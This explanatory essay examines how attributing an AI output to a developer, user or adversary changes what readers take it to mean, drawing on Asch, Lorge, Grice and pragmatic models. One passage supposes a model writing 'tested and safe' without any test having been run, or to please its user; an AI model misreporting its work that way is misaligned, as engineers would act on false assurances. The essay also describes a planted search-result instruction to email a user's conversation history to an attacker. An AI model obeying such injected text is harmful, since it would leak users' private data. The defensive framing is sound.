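# How the attributed source of an AI output changes what readers take it to mean

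## One output, three possible sources

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output often comes with a source label, meaning any indication, true or false, of where the text came from. The social psychologist Solomon Asch argued in the 1940s that an author's name can change what readers take a statement to mean, as well as how much they trust it. This matters in practice for AI output because the same words can come from the company that built or deployed the model, a user who asked for them, or somebody who means harm.

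An engineer reads the sentence "The migration has been tested and is safe to run" in a model's output and has to decide whether to run the migration. A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database or moves its contents, and a faulty one can destroy data.

Suppose a label credits the sentence to the developer's test report. Then "tested" refers to a particular run on a particular copy of the database, and the engineer can ask for the log of that run. "Safe" means that the run met whatever standard the developer uses.

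Suppose instead that a colleague preparing a release notice asked the model for one line saying that the migration was tested and safe. In that case, the sentence is a draft. It becomes a claim only if the colleague sends it out, and the tests may still be scheduled for tomorrow when the model writes it.

In the last case, the sentence comes from a known adversary, a party the reader has reason to believe wants to mislead or harm them. An attacker put it on a web page, and the model copied it from there. The engineer learns that somebody wants the script to run, which is, if anything, a reason not to run it.

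The wording makes the source matter more, because "has been tested" doesn't specify a tester and "safe" doesn't specify a danger. The reader has to supply both, and the source is the obvious place to get them. A reader who knows the source can also consider how likely that party would be to write these words if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false.

### How an output comes about

All three attributions are plausible, because each party can influence the text. The developer does so first, through training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, explains that the models can continue any text, but that fine-tuning (a later round of training) has fitted them to conversations in which they play a single part, the assistant. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written description of the character it wants. Askell and Carlsmith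 state in that document, *Claude's Constitution*, that it directly shapes how Claude behaves. A developer therefore influences every sentence, including those it never foresaw. If training has left a model prone to report success, the model can write "tested and safe" even though nobody ran a test or asked for the phrase.

Another possible source is the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before a conversation, usually by the developer or by the business deploying the model. Users seldom see it. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out that most providers keep these prompts confidential, and that users may then attribute to the model's nature what actually comes from a prompt. In an example from Askell and Carlsmith, an airline's system prompt might forbid any talk of current weather because customers could mistake it for advice about delays. The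 customer sees only an assistant that will not discuss the weather. A system prompt could also require every status message to end with a line about safety, and the engineer would have no way of telling that the line came from the prompt.

The user's request comes next, followed by whatever the model fetches with tools, which are programs it can call, for instance, to search the web or run code. The application adds the tool's result to the conversation and runs the model again on the longer text. Neumann and colleagues reproduce an example in which a user asks for a basketball score and a search returns two results, one containing the score and the other a planted instruction to email the user's conversation history to an attacker. The model ignores the instruction and gives the score. An attacker could instead plant a statement, and a model could repeat it in its answer as though it were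 a finding.

Askell and Carlsmith call search results, shared documents and tool output "conversational inputs", and ask Claude to treat any instructions in them as information, not orders. They also include reports that Claude receives from other copies of Claude working under it. So the migration sentence may have passed through several models before the engineer reads it.

Provenance is this actual history: which model produced an output, under whose instructions, and who passed it on. It usually involves more than one party. The developer trained the habit of brisk summaries, the user wanted a single line, and a tool returned a log that the model skimmed. A label reading "from the developer" identifies only one of these contributors. OpenAI has itself moved towards sorting failures by where they start. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares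 the *Model Spec* of October 2026 with an earlier version. He reports that the ranking of whose instructions prevail stayed fundamentally the same, but the list of risks now distinguishes manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. He objects that the entry for the model's own failures combines bad goals with botched execution. The objection also applies to the migration sentence, since a model could write "tested" either to please its user or because it misread a log.

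### Understanding differently and judging differently

A source label can affect a reader in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a meaning change, the reader takes the same words to say or do something different when the label changes. In an evaluation change, the reader understands the words the same way but agrees with, trusts or likes them to a different degree.

The meaning changes most clearly when the source is the user's draft. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish a sincere assertion, which the speaker puts forward as true on their own behalf, from a performative one, which both sides know doesn't directly express the speaker's views. A persuasive essay written to order is performative, and so is a requested line for a release notice, as long as both sides know it was requested. The colleague who asked for the line knows this, but the engineer who gets it in a forwarded message doesn't,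 and will reasonably take it for a report. A true label would tell the engineer that the line was requested and so change what it means to them.

The adversary is a harder case. A lie works only if the victim understands it as they would understand the truth. An engineer who learns that an attacker wrote the sentence may still take it to say that tests took place and went well, but stop believing it. That is an evaluation change. The engineer may also come to see the sentence as an attempt to get the script run, which is a meaning change under the definition because the reader now takes the words to *do* something else. Both changes can happen at once. Researchers have to decide beforehand whether to count changes in a sentence's perceived purpose or only changes in its content.

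Suppose researchers show the sentence to two groups of engineers and ask whether they agree that the migration is safe to run. In this invented example, 80 in 100 agree when the sentence carries the developer's name, and 30 in 100 agree when a note says that a user requested the wording. The engineers may trust users less than developers, or they may trust the user fully but read the sentence as a template, which gives them nothing to agree with. Both explanations fit the same agreement figures, and a larger sample would not show which is correct.

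Asking engineers to put the sentence in their own words can show whether they took it as a report. One writes, "They ran the tests and it passed, though I wouldn't rely on it." Another writes, "It's the text somebody wanted for the announcement. No idea whether anyone has tested anything." The first took the sentence as a report and doubts it, while the second did not take it as a report at all. Paraphrases also reveal changes in understanding when agreement stays the same. An engineer who already knows the migration is harmless will agree with the sentence under any source label, even if the label changes what they take it to mean.

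One weakness of this method is that readers' distrust affects how they word their answers. A sceptical reader might write "they claim it passed", so the scorers need a rule for the word "claim". It helps if the scorers do not know which label each reader saw, and if readers also answer a narrower question, such as whether, according to the message, a test run has already taken place.

A misreading is an interpretation that does not fit how the output was actually produced and used. A change in meaning need not involve a misreading. If the colleague did ask for the wording, the engineer misread the line by first taking it for a test report, and the label corrected the mistake. A false label would instead mislead a careful reader. Identifying a misreading therefore requires knowing the output's provenance, and for most text in circulation nobody outside the exchange does.

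### Kinds of source label

The most familiar label is a visible notice beside or above the text, such as "AI-generated" or "Draft written at a user's request". Whoever publishes the text decides whether to add one, and anyone who shares it can leave the notice off.

A name can also appear in the text itself, as in "Test report, database team: the migration has been tested and is safe to run." Such a name stays with the words when they are copied, but it is also the easiest kind to fake, since anybody can type it. Askell and Carlsmith discuss how a model faces this problem when a user's message contains a passage supposedly from Anthropic or the business running the service. They write that, without some verification, Claude should be wary of trusting the passage more than it trusts the user. They say Claude can be less wary if the passage is only a request for more caution, since Claude would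 follow that request from the user anyway.

A role tag marks a passage as coming from the system prompt, the user, the assistant or a tool. Models read these tags, but people rarely see them. OpenAI defines the role as the field that "specifies the source of each message" and ranks instructions by it. Text from tools and from the assistant ranks lowest and has no authority of its own. The application sets the tag, and the model cannot. The tag identifies the source less strictly than the definition suggests, because developers can use the "user" role for any data they want to give the model, and can send messages under the "assistant" role that the model never generated. If the migration sentence appears in the conversation under the model's own tag, someone else may therefore have written it.

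The remaining kind is outside the visible text. Metadata is information attached to a file, such as the name of the program that made it and the time. A cryptographic signature is stronger. The signer uses a secret key to compute a number from the exact text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the owner of the secret key signed that text. The check fails if even one letter has changed. But a reader needs software to see either metadata or a signature, and both are lost when someone copies the sentence into a chat. A valid signature from the developer's key on the migration sentence would show that the developer's system issued it, but not whether the system did so after a test or because a user wanted a line for a notice.

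### How experiments separate the label from the text

When readers prefer passages labelled as human work, the label may have swayed them, or the human passages may have been better. Experimenters separate these explanations by varying the label while keeping the text fixed. Readers see no source in the blind condition, the true source in the correctly labelled condition, and a false source in the counterfactual condition.

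Haverals and Martin (2025) used all three in *The human-authorship halo*. They took thirty pairs of short passages that retell the same trivial episode on a bus, each pair in a set style such as Cockney or science fiction. One passage in each pair came from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, the other from GPT-4. They asked 556 people and 13 language models to choose the passage that better fitted the style. Each person saw only one condition, so nobody could notice the labels changing. The figures give the share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage.

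| Judges | Blind | Correctly labelled | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

The gap between the two labelled conditions is 13.7 percentage points among people (61.5% versus 47.8%) and 34.3 points among the models. Compared with the blind condition, the true label lowered people's figure for GPT-4's passages by 7.5 points, and the false label raised it by 6.2.

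Without a blind condition, in which readers see no label, higher trust in human-labeled text can easily be mistaken for a penalty on AI-labeled text. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge fallacious arguments, found that participants gave text with a human label trust ratings 0.76 higher than text with an AI label. The group that saw no label gave ratings 0.86 below those for the human label, roughly level with those for the AI label. On these numbers, the human label raised trust, while the AI label had almost no effect.

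To compare results across studies, researchers convert such gaps into effect sizes. For two proportions the usual measure is Cohen's *h*:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

With *p*₁ = 0.615 and *p*₂ = 0.478, this comes to 1.803 − 1.527, or 0.28. For the models, *h* is 0.70. The formula uses the arcsine because a ten-point difference means more near the ends of the scale than in the middle. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent gives an *h* of 0.20, while a rise from 5 to 15 per cent gives 0.34. For ratings, the measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). If average trust falls from 5.0 to 4.4 and the standard deviation is 1.2, *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large for both measures, though these are rough guides.

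Neither measure can show which kind of change took place. That depends on what the experimenter asked. Haverals and Martin asked which passage was the better match, which is a question of evaluation. In its short explanations, Claude Sonnet 4 picked out Queneau's invented science-fiction vocabulary both times, praising it under the true labels and criticizing it as excessive when the labels were swapped. The Cockney passage is less clear-cut. One model called Queneau's version "caricatured" under the false label, and reading a passage as a caricature arguably means reading it as doing something other than portraying a voice. To measure meaning change directly, an experimenter could keep the three conditions and the same *h*, but count the readers whose paraphrase mentions a test that took place rather than the readers who would run the script.

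## Lorge's and Asch's experiments with attributed quotations

The psychologist Irving Lorge measured how an author's name changes people's agreement with a quotation. Solomon Asch later argued that Lorge had probably been measuring a change in how people understood the quotation, without realizing it. Lorge collected his data in 1934 and published them in 1936 in *Prestige, Suggestion, and Attitudes*. Asch re-examined the experiment in *The Doctrine of Suggestion, Prestige and Imitation in Social Psychology* (1948), using some of the original figures, which Lorge had given him. He chose this experiment because he thought it was one of the more careful ones in the field.

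### How Lorge's experiment worked

Lorge's participants were 99 unemployed adults working for New York City's Emergency Relief Bureau, who took part as one of their regular duties. They first rated, on a five-point scale, how much they respected the political opinions of public figures, newspapers and political groups. Lorge used these ratings as his measure of prestige.

The participants also read 50 short quotations, most of them on political and economic questions. Each had two names under it, and Lorge told the participants that one was the real author. They chose the name they thought was right and rated how far they agreed with the quotation, again on a five-point scale. Between two weeks and a month later, they rated the same quotations again, this time with only the real author's name. Anyone who had guessed wrong therefore judged the same words under two different names.

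Asch discusses a quotation about people with property and people without it, who "have ever formed two distinct classes". Participants chose between Karl Marx and John Adams as its author. Lorge's answer was Adams, but 75 participants chose Marx. Suppose one of them has given Marx the worst rating, 5, and Adams a middling 3. She rates the sentence 4 when she thinks Marx wrote it, and 2 when she learns that Adams did. Her rating of the author and her agreement with the sentence have both improved by two points.

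Lorge made this calculation for every wrong guess and grouped the results across all quotations by how much the participant's regard for the author had changed. In the table, a plus sign means a change for the better.

| Change in regard for the author | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in agreement | −0.19 | −0.30 | −0.17 | −0.13 | +0.31 | +0.56 | +0.94 | +0.96 |

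In every group, agreement rose or fell with regard for the author, and it changed more when the new author was the more respected one. Lorge concluded that a rise in the author's prestige raises the rating of a quotation "regardless of the merit of the quotations". He explained the asymmetry with Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that rewards change behaviour more than punishments do, since a respected name would act as a reward and a despised one as a punishment.

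Lorge was describing a change in how people evaluated quotations, but he never asked anyone what they took a quotation to mean, so his ratings could not have shown whether their understanding changed as well. He told Asch in conversation that he had not meant to deny that it could.

### Asch's two theses

Asch calls the usual explanation Thesis I. It treats the statement as a fixed object and the name attached to it as a quantity of prestige, which raises or lowers agreement whatever the statement is about. Taken strictly, Thesis I implies that a respected name should raise agreement with a statement as much as with one that contradicts it.

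Under Thesis II, the reader uses the author's name to work out what the statement means and does, and only then agrees or disagrees with it as understood. The woman who disagreed with "Marx" and agreed with "Adams" may therefore have judged two different claims with the same wording, without changing her mind.

Asch had proposed this in a 1940 article, writing that an apparent change of opinion can lie in "the object of judgment, rather than in the judgment of the object". Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003) describes one of Asch's early experiments, in which students learned that their peers either looked down on "politicians" or admired them. Students who heard the low opinion took the word to mean corrupt officials like those of Tammany Hall, the New York political machine, while the others thought of statesmen such as Franklin D. Roosevelt. A student could therefore rate politicians more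 highly after hearing that others admired them without thinking any better of Tammany Hall. Cohen cites Asch's 1948 paper for this experiment, but it isn't there and seems to come from the 1940 article.

Under Thesis I, someone who gives a quotation the same rating under both names has resisted an irrational influence, whereas under Thesis II, that person may have failed to notice that the author matters. Asch adds that Lorge's materials fit Thesis II better, since Lorge attributed political statements to political figures and parties. If prestige worked regardless of content, musicians or athletes would have done just as well.

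### The passage credited to Bridges or Johnston

Asch tested his view by having two groups of college students read the same passages under different authors' names and describe in their own words "what the statement means". One passage came from Eric Johnston, president of the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses. He wrote that the old capitalism of low wages and maximum profits, which refused to bargain with unions and fought regulation, was "a thing of the past". One group saw the passage under Johnston's name, and the other saw it under the name of Harry Bridges, a well-known union leader.

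When the passage was attributed to Bridges, one student wrote that "there is not much possibility of exploiting labor today as in the past", because business had to yield to unions and public opinion. Another read it as opposing any attempt to take away labour's powers, and a third guessed that it came from a speech to recruit union members. When it was attributed to Johnston, one student wrote that "if capitalism is to continue, it will have to be enlightened capitalism". Another took Johnston to mean that some softening of extreme competition was both inevitable and desirable. Asch sums up the Bridges reading as a defence of labour's gains and the Johnston reading as a policy in the interest of business.

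Most of this difference concerns the speaker's purpose. Readers under either name could accept that the old capitalism was finished and still disagree about whether the speaker was announcing a union victory or advising fellow businessmen. But one student who saw Bridges's name took the passage to predict "the end of big business", which would be false in some cases where Johnston's claim is true. The paraphrases therefore include at least one change of content as well as several changes of purpose.

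They also show that readers can understand a statement without approving of what it describes. The student who read Bridges as describing the end of exploitation called the statement true and added, "I rather wish it were not."

Of the 35 students who saw Johnston's name, six refused to believe that he was the author. One objected, "This doesn't sound like a member of the Chamber of Commerce." None of the students who saw Bridges's name doubted that he was the author. Asch doesn't report how many students were in that group, but if it was also about 35, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 40 tries. The six doubters were comparing the passage with what they knew of Johnston, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an author's prestige automatically transfers to his words. They were wrong, since Johnston did write the passage, so readers can reject a true source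 label when the text doesn't fit what they expect of the source.

In his 1948 report of this test, Asch prints five replies for each name and calls them "quite representative", but he describes no scheme for sorting the replies and no independent scorers. He gives no counts apart from the six refusals, and no statistical test. Readers have to trust that he didn't pick the ten most striking answers. Some of the replies also describe the author more than the passage. The student who wrote "Bridges has fought for labor all his life" knew this beforehand, and could have used it to fill the space for lack of much to say about the passage.

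### What Asch found in Lorge's figures

As a control, Asch used 583 cases from Lorge's data in which a participant had guessed the wrong author but respected that author and the true one equally. Prestige could not have changed these ratings. About half of them stayed the same the second time. The other half changed, slightly more often towards agreement than away from it, which shows how much people's answers vary over a few weeks without any influence from prestige.

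Even where regard for the author had changed, "no change" was by far the most common outcome in the ratings of agreement, and some ratings moved in the opposite direction to the author's prestige. Asch accepted that Lorge's effect was real but called it weak. Even when regard changed by four points, the largest change, agreement changed by less than one point on average.

He also found that Lorge's analysis gave more weight to unclear quotations. Only wrong guesses could produce a change of author, so quotations that most people attributed correctly contributed few cases, as did participants who knew the authors' views well. To show that the guesses followed content, Asch picked 20 quotations and, before looking at the scores, sorted them by how plainly the wording pointed to one author. Participants named the right author 76 per cent of the time where the wording pointed to the true source,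 57 per cent where it was ambiguous and 29 per cent where it pointed to the wrong one.

Asch then compared the three quotations whose ratings followed the author most closely with three whose ratings hardly followed the author. The correlation between change in regard for the author and change in agreement with the quotation was 0.50 to 0.71 for the first three and 0.08 or less for the second three. He thought the second three were so definite that a new author could not seriously alter their content, and that they were more likely to change the reader's opinion of the author. Several of the other quotations could be read in more than one way.

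This fits Thesis II, but six quotations are very few, and Asch said the selection wasn't comprehensive. One quotation that shifted, a passage by Marx comparing capital to a greedy farmer exhausting the soil, is also no vaguer than the ones that didn't. One that didn't shift is an attack on the "parasitic capitalistic class" by the Communist leader Earl Browder. Only 13 people had credited it to the other possible author, Roosevelt, so the author could have changed only for them. A correlation near zero in so small a group is weak evidence that the wording kept the passage from shifting.

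Asch's objection to the law of effect is stronger. Forty-seven per cent of the quotations moved to a less respected author (the "punishment" group) had started with the best possible rating, while only 20 per cent of those moved to a more respected author had started with the worst. If people hold on to their extreme ratings, as Asch suggested, ratings in the "punishment" group were harder to change. Lorge's figures therefore give no reason to think that a more respected name raises ratings more than a less respected one lowers them.

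Asch also suspected that students in an experiment by Muzafer Sherif had ranked passages by guessing which ones the experimenter expected them to like, rather than by judging which were better. Sherif had asked them to rank 16 short prose passages by literary quality. Each carried a famous writer's name, although Robert Louis Stevenson had written them all. The rankings partly followed the students' opinions of the named writers, with average correlations between 0.30 and 0.53. Sherif had chosen passages of about equal quality, so the students had almost nothing but the names to judge by. If Asch was right, the names changed only the answers the students gave, not their understanding or opinion of the passages. The same doubt applies to any experiment that asks people to judge texts they can't otherwise tell apart.

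### What Asch did not claim

Asch explicitly denied that people who change their ratings are necessarily right to do so. Readers who use the author to interpret a statement can still reach a false conclusion if they know little about the author or have been told something untrue. He allowed that bias could affect how a person interprets a statement, and that prestige in the ordinary sense might exist. But he claimed that Lorge and the others had not observed it, because they had never checked what their participants understood the statements to mean.

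Asch also admitted that respect for an author might have an irrational origin. Someone may have come to dislike Bridges for no good reason and then sensibly used that dislike to interpret a statement attributed to him. Asch answered only that the same question would then arise about how the dislike was formed.

### The quotation about "a little rebellion"

Many retellings of this research use a different example, in which readers see the sentence "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing" attributed to either Thomas Jefferson or Lenin. Jefferson wrote it in a 1787 letter to James Madison. The sentence doesn't appear in Asch's 1948 paper, where he reports only one of his own tests in detail, the one with Bridges and Johnston.

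Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, trace the Jefferson and Lenin test to the 1936 article, which they credit to Lorge and Curtiss. They report that people agreed more with the sentence when it was attributed to Jefferson, but they took this finding from a 2004 textbook by Gordon Moskowitz and could not calculate the size of the original effect. Asch's 1948 paper reproduces only eight of Lorge's 50 quotations, so it can't confirm that the test came from the 1936 article.

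The version in which "rebellion" changes its meaning comes from Asch's textbook *Social Psychology* (1952), where he gave the fuller account he had promised four years earlier. Readers tended to take the word to mean political agitation when they thought the author was Jefferson, and violent revolution when they thought it was Lenin. The example has lasted because "rebellion" can mean either. Writers disagree about whose experiment it was because the finding about agreement goes back to Lorge and the finding about interpretation to Asch.

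### The Many Labs replication

Klein and colleagues ran the agreement test again as part of Many Labs, a project that repeated 13 psychological findings with the same materials in many places. The project tested 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them from the United States. Participants rated how much they agreed with a quotation attributed to either George Washington, whom the researchers expected them to like, or Osama bin Laden.

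People agreed more when they saw Washington's name. The effect was fairly small but not in doubt (Cohen's *d* = 0.32, 99 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.39). It was statistically significant in only 47 per cent of the samples, but many of them had about 80 to 100 people, and a sample of 80 would detect an effect of this size only about three times in ten. No sample showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

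The effect was stronger in the United States than elsewhere, which makes sense if readers need to know and care about the two men. But the difference was tiny, accounting for about 0.1% of the variation in ratings, and Klein and colleagues offer it only as part of the reason results differed between samples.

This is good evidence for the pattern Lorge reported, but the researchers asked only about agreement, so it is not evidence for or against Asch's explanation. Some later experimenters, including a few who study text attributed to machines, have also asked readers for their interpretations.

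Many Labs also had no blind condition, so it can't show whether Washington's name raised agreement or bin Laden's lowered it. Asch had already remarked in a footnote that a full study would need statements with no author attached. Paul Hanel and his co-workers later measured agreement, as Lorge had, with bland quotations from politicians, including Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, in blind, correctly labelled and counterfactual conditions. According to WVTF's *Why Partisanship Changes How People React To Noncontroversial Statements* (2019), partisans agreed with the quotations unless they believed that an opponent had said them. A friendly name added little to agreement. *The source attribution effect*, by Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues, presents this as disagreement produced by the source alone, over sayings that do not otherwise divide people.

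### Averaging or change of meaning

The most exact criticism of Asch's idea came from research on first impressions of people. In 1946 he had given students lists of traits that were identical except that one person was "warm" and the other "cold", and the students described two very different characters. Asch believed that this one word had changed the meaning of the others in the list. For instance, "quick" suggests a smooth and assured person when paired with "skilful", but a merely hurried one when paired with "clumsy".

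Norman Anderson, a psychologist who built mathematical models of judgement, replied from the 1960s onwards that arithmetic was enough. In his model each trait has a fixed value *s* and a weight *w*, and the overall impression *R* is their weighted average:

*R* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Replacing "warm" with "cold" lowers the average even though every other word keeps its value. One finding seemed to count against this. When people rate a single trait within a list, they rate it more favourably if the traits around it are good ones. Anderson explained this as a halo effect, in which the rater's liking for the whole person leaks into the rating of the part. The rating *c* of a single trait then mixes its own fixed value with the overall impression:

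*c* = *ks* + (1 − *k*)*R*

Here *k* is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller it is, the more the overall impression colours the rating.

The averaging formula can also be applied to quotations, with the statement as one item and the author as another. If a statement worth 3 on a scale where 5 is the most favourable has four times the author's weight, replacing an author worth 1 with an author worth 5 raises the rating from 2.6 to 3.4. If the two have equal weight, the rating rises from 2 to 4. A vague statement plausibly gets less weight than a clear one, so its rating should shift further when the author changes, even if no word changes its meaning. Asch's comparison of clear and vague quotations therefore wouldn't establish whether the author changes what a statement means, even if it included hundreds of quotations.

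David Hamilton and Mark Zanna answered Anderson in 1974. They objected that earlier tests had asked how likeable a trait was, which measures evaluation and could hardly reveal a change of meaning. They asked about the trait's connotations instead. For "proud", a suitable scale runs from "confident" to "conceited". Participants gave such words a more favourable sense when they appeared alongside favourable traits, and Hamilton and Zanna concluded that context does change what a trait word means.

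Defenders of averaging can reply that "confident" is a compliment and "conceited" an insult, so a halo effect would shift the answers in the same direction as a change of meaning. Opponents can answer that a halo effect should make any compliment more likely, yet nobody takes "proud" to mean "punctual". To decide between them, an experiment would need interpretations that differ in meaning but are equally flattering.

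The Bridges and Johnston passage comes close to that. A defence of labour's gains and a programme for enlightened business differ in meaning, and neither reading is obviously more favourable. A halo effect would make readers like the passage more or less, but it's hard to see how it could turn a business policy into a union victory. Asch's paraphrases are badly documented, but they are the right kind of evidence, and on this point they are stronger evidence against the averaging account than a scale of connotations can be. The best reply for defenders of that account is that the students were reporting what they knew about the two men.

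Cohen's later experiments support Asch. In the first, liberal and conservative students read a news report about a welfare policy, either very generous or very harsh, and were told that most Democrats or most Republicans supported it. On a seven-point scale, liberals rated the policy 5.46 when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 without. Whether the policy was generous or harsh did not directly affect either group's ratings. In a fourth study, Cohen found that party support worked by changing the facts people assumed about the policy and the moral values they connected with it, much as Thesis II would predict.

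Endorsing a policy is different from writing a sentence, though, and the two groups in the first study also read different text. The report quoted politicians from both parties, and their remarks changed with the endorsement. The Republican version quoted a Republican assuring readers that the policy would not undermine the work ethic, while the Democratic version quoted a Democrat promising that it would relieve the poor. Some of the effect may have come from these remarks, and not only from the politicians' party.

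## Why a source can rightly change what a statement means

Asch described readers who used an author's name to interpret a statement, but he left open whether their interpretations were correct. On the philosopher Paul Grice's account, what somebody means by a sentence depends on the effect they intend it to have on an audience. This gives readers a reason to consider who wrote it, because a reader who is wrong about the author can be wrong about the meaning.

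### Grice on what a speaker means

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguishes two uses of the verb "to mean". Spots mean measles only if the patient actually has measles. Three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken, because that is what the conductor meant by them.

Grice then argues that to mean something, a person must intend to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief, "by means of the recognition of this intention". He illustrates this with a man who shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he had come across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would make him suspicious only if he thought somebody was trying to inform him and wasn't just doodling. Grice concludes that only the drawing means something in his sense.

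An engineer can learn from a test log no matter who left it open on the screen. But the sentence "The migration has been tested and is safe to run" gives her a reason to believe that tests took place only if she thinks somebody is trying to tell her so. If a colleague had asked a model for that wording, the intention she was relying on isn't there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* distinguishes what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on one occasion. The general meaning is the same under every source label, but what somebody meant by the sentence may differ.

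An ordinary liar satisfies Grice's definition. He wants the engineer to believe that the tests went well, and to believe it partly because she can see that he wants her to. An attacker who plants the sentence on a web page for a model to copy is more like the man in one of Grice's examples who leaves someone else's handkerchief near a murder scene to mislead the detective. The trick fails if the detective recognizes the intention, and Grice denies that the handkerchief means anything. The planted sentence has a meaning in English, but the helpful speaker the engineer thinks she is hearing doesn't exist.

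Grice also excludes a speaker's further aims from what the speaker means. If I tell a man something to get him to act, the action I hope for is not part of what I mean. By this rule, an engineer who realizes that an attacker wants the script run has discovered a motive, and the student who guessed that the Bridges passage came from a recruiting speech was also describing one. An experimenter who followed Grice strictly would therefore count fewer meaning changes than one who also counted changes in the words' purpose.

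### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice later proposed that listeners work out what speakers mean by assuming that they cooperate, which includes being truthful, informative and brief. The Rational Speech Act model turns this proposal into probabilities. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out in three steps:

*L*₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × ⟦*u*⟧(*s*)

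*S*₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(*α* [log *L*₀(*s* | *u*) − *C*(*u*)])

*L*₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × *S*₁(*u* | *s*)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, *u* is an utterance, and *P*(*s*) is how likely the listener thought that state was before hearing *u*. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to one. *L*₀ is an imaginary literal listener, who rules out every state in which the utterance is false (⟦*u*⟧(*s*) is 1 if *u* is true in *s*, and 0 otherwise). *S*₁ is a speaker who prefers utterances that would lead this literal listener to the right state, with a penalty *C*(*u*) for long or awkward wording. The number *α* sets how consistently the speaker picks the best utterance. *L*₁ is the realistic listener, who considers how likely such a speaker would be to choose these words in each state.

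Suppose a speaker has to pick out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, using a single word, and says "blue". The literal listener considers the two blue objects equally likely. A speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits only that object. With *α* = 1 and no costs, that speaker says "blue" a third of the time, while one who means the blue square says it half the time. The realistic listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4. This shift from even odds comes entirely from assumptions about the speaker. If a machine had drawn the word at random without looking at the objects, "blue" would give the listener no information about which object to pick.

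Beliefs about a particular speaker enter the model in several places, one of which is the meaning of the words. "Heavy" applies to anything above a certain weight, and the listener has to infer the speaker's threshold. Scontras and colleagues point out that a backpack an Olympic athlete calls heavy probably weighs more than one a preschooler calls heavy. "Safe" works the same way. If a bank's database team calls a database migration safe, they may mean that it can't lose a single record, while a hobbyist may mean that it probably won't crash. The same sentence can be false by the bank's standard and true by the hobbyist's, so here the source changes the content of the statement.

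What a statement implies also depends on what the speaker knows. Someone who says that John ate "some of the pizza" normally implies that he left some, but not if the speaker has seen only a plate of crumbs and not the box. Likewise, "most checks passed" implies that some failed if the engineer who wrote it had read the whole test log, but not if they had read only the first page.

The model also needs an assumption about what the speaker wants. The basic version assumes a speaker who only wants to inform. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, add a wish to persuade:

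*U* = *U*(inform) + *β* × *U*(persuade)

The larger *β* is, the more the speaker cares about persuading the listener of a chosen conclusion. When *β* is large, weak evidence for a claim can count against it. A prosecutor who had strong evidence would present it, so calling only one circumstantial witness suggests they have nothing better.

Barnett and colleagues tested this with a game in which two contestants could see five sticks that were hidden from a judge. One contestant wanted the judge to decide that the sticks were longer than five inches on average, the other that they were shorter, and each could reveal one stick. The 723 participants first said which sticks they expected each contestant to show, and then acted as judges. About two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw a stick only an inch past the midpoint, their belief moved away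 from the contestant's side, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other participants stayed near neutral, at 50.1. The backfire appeared where the model predicted it, but the researchers measured people's expectations instead of assigning them at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

A persuasive speaker in this model still cares about the truth to some extent, but a known adversary may not. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) therefore adds the speaker's type, honest or deceptive, to what the listener has to infer.

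Readers probably don't do all this arithmetic. Relevance theory, a rival account descended from Grice's work, proposes a shortcut. As Unger and Buschmeier (2025) describe it in *Conversational Implicatures*, readers take the interpretation that comes to mind most easily and stop there if it makes the utterance worth their attention, given the speaker's abilities and preferences. A source label would then matter mostly because it changes which interpretation comes to mind first. An engineer who sees "test report" above the sentence may never consider that it could be a draft.

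### The migration sentence in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sentence has a 0.95 probability of being true if it is a report, 0.5 if a user requested the wording, and 0.1 if an adversary planted it. The engineer uses the source label to judge which of these it is.

| Source label | Report | Requested wording | Planted claim | Belief that the sentence is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
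| Developer | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| User | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Adversary | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.16 |

The last column averages the three truth rates, weighted by the chances in the same row. For the developer label, that is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.897.

The engineer trusts reports equally in every row. Her belief falls from 0.90 to 0.71 because she is less sure that the sentence is a report, so the whole drop comes from a meaning change. Another engineer could take the sentence as a report under both labels and think that users' reports are true 71 per cent of the time. Her belief would also be 0.71, but through an evaluation change alone.

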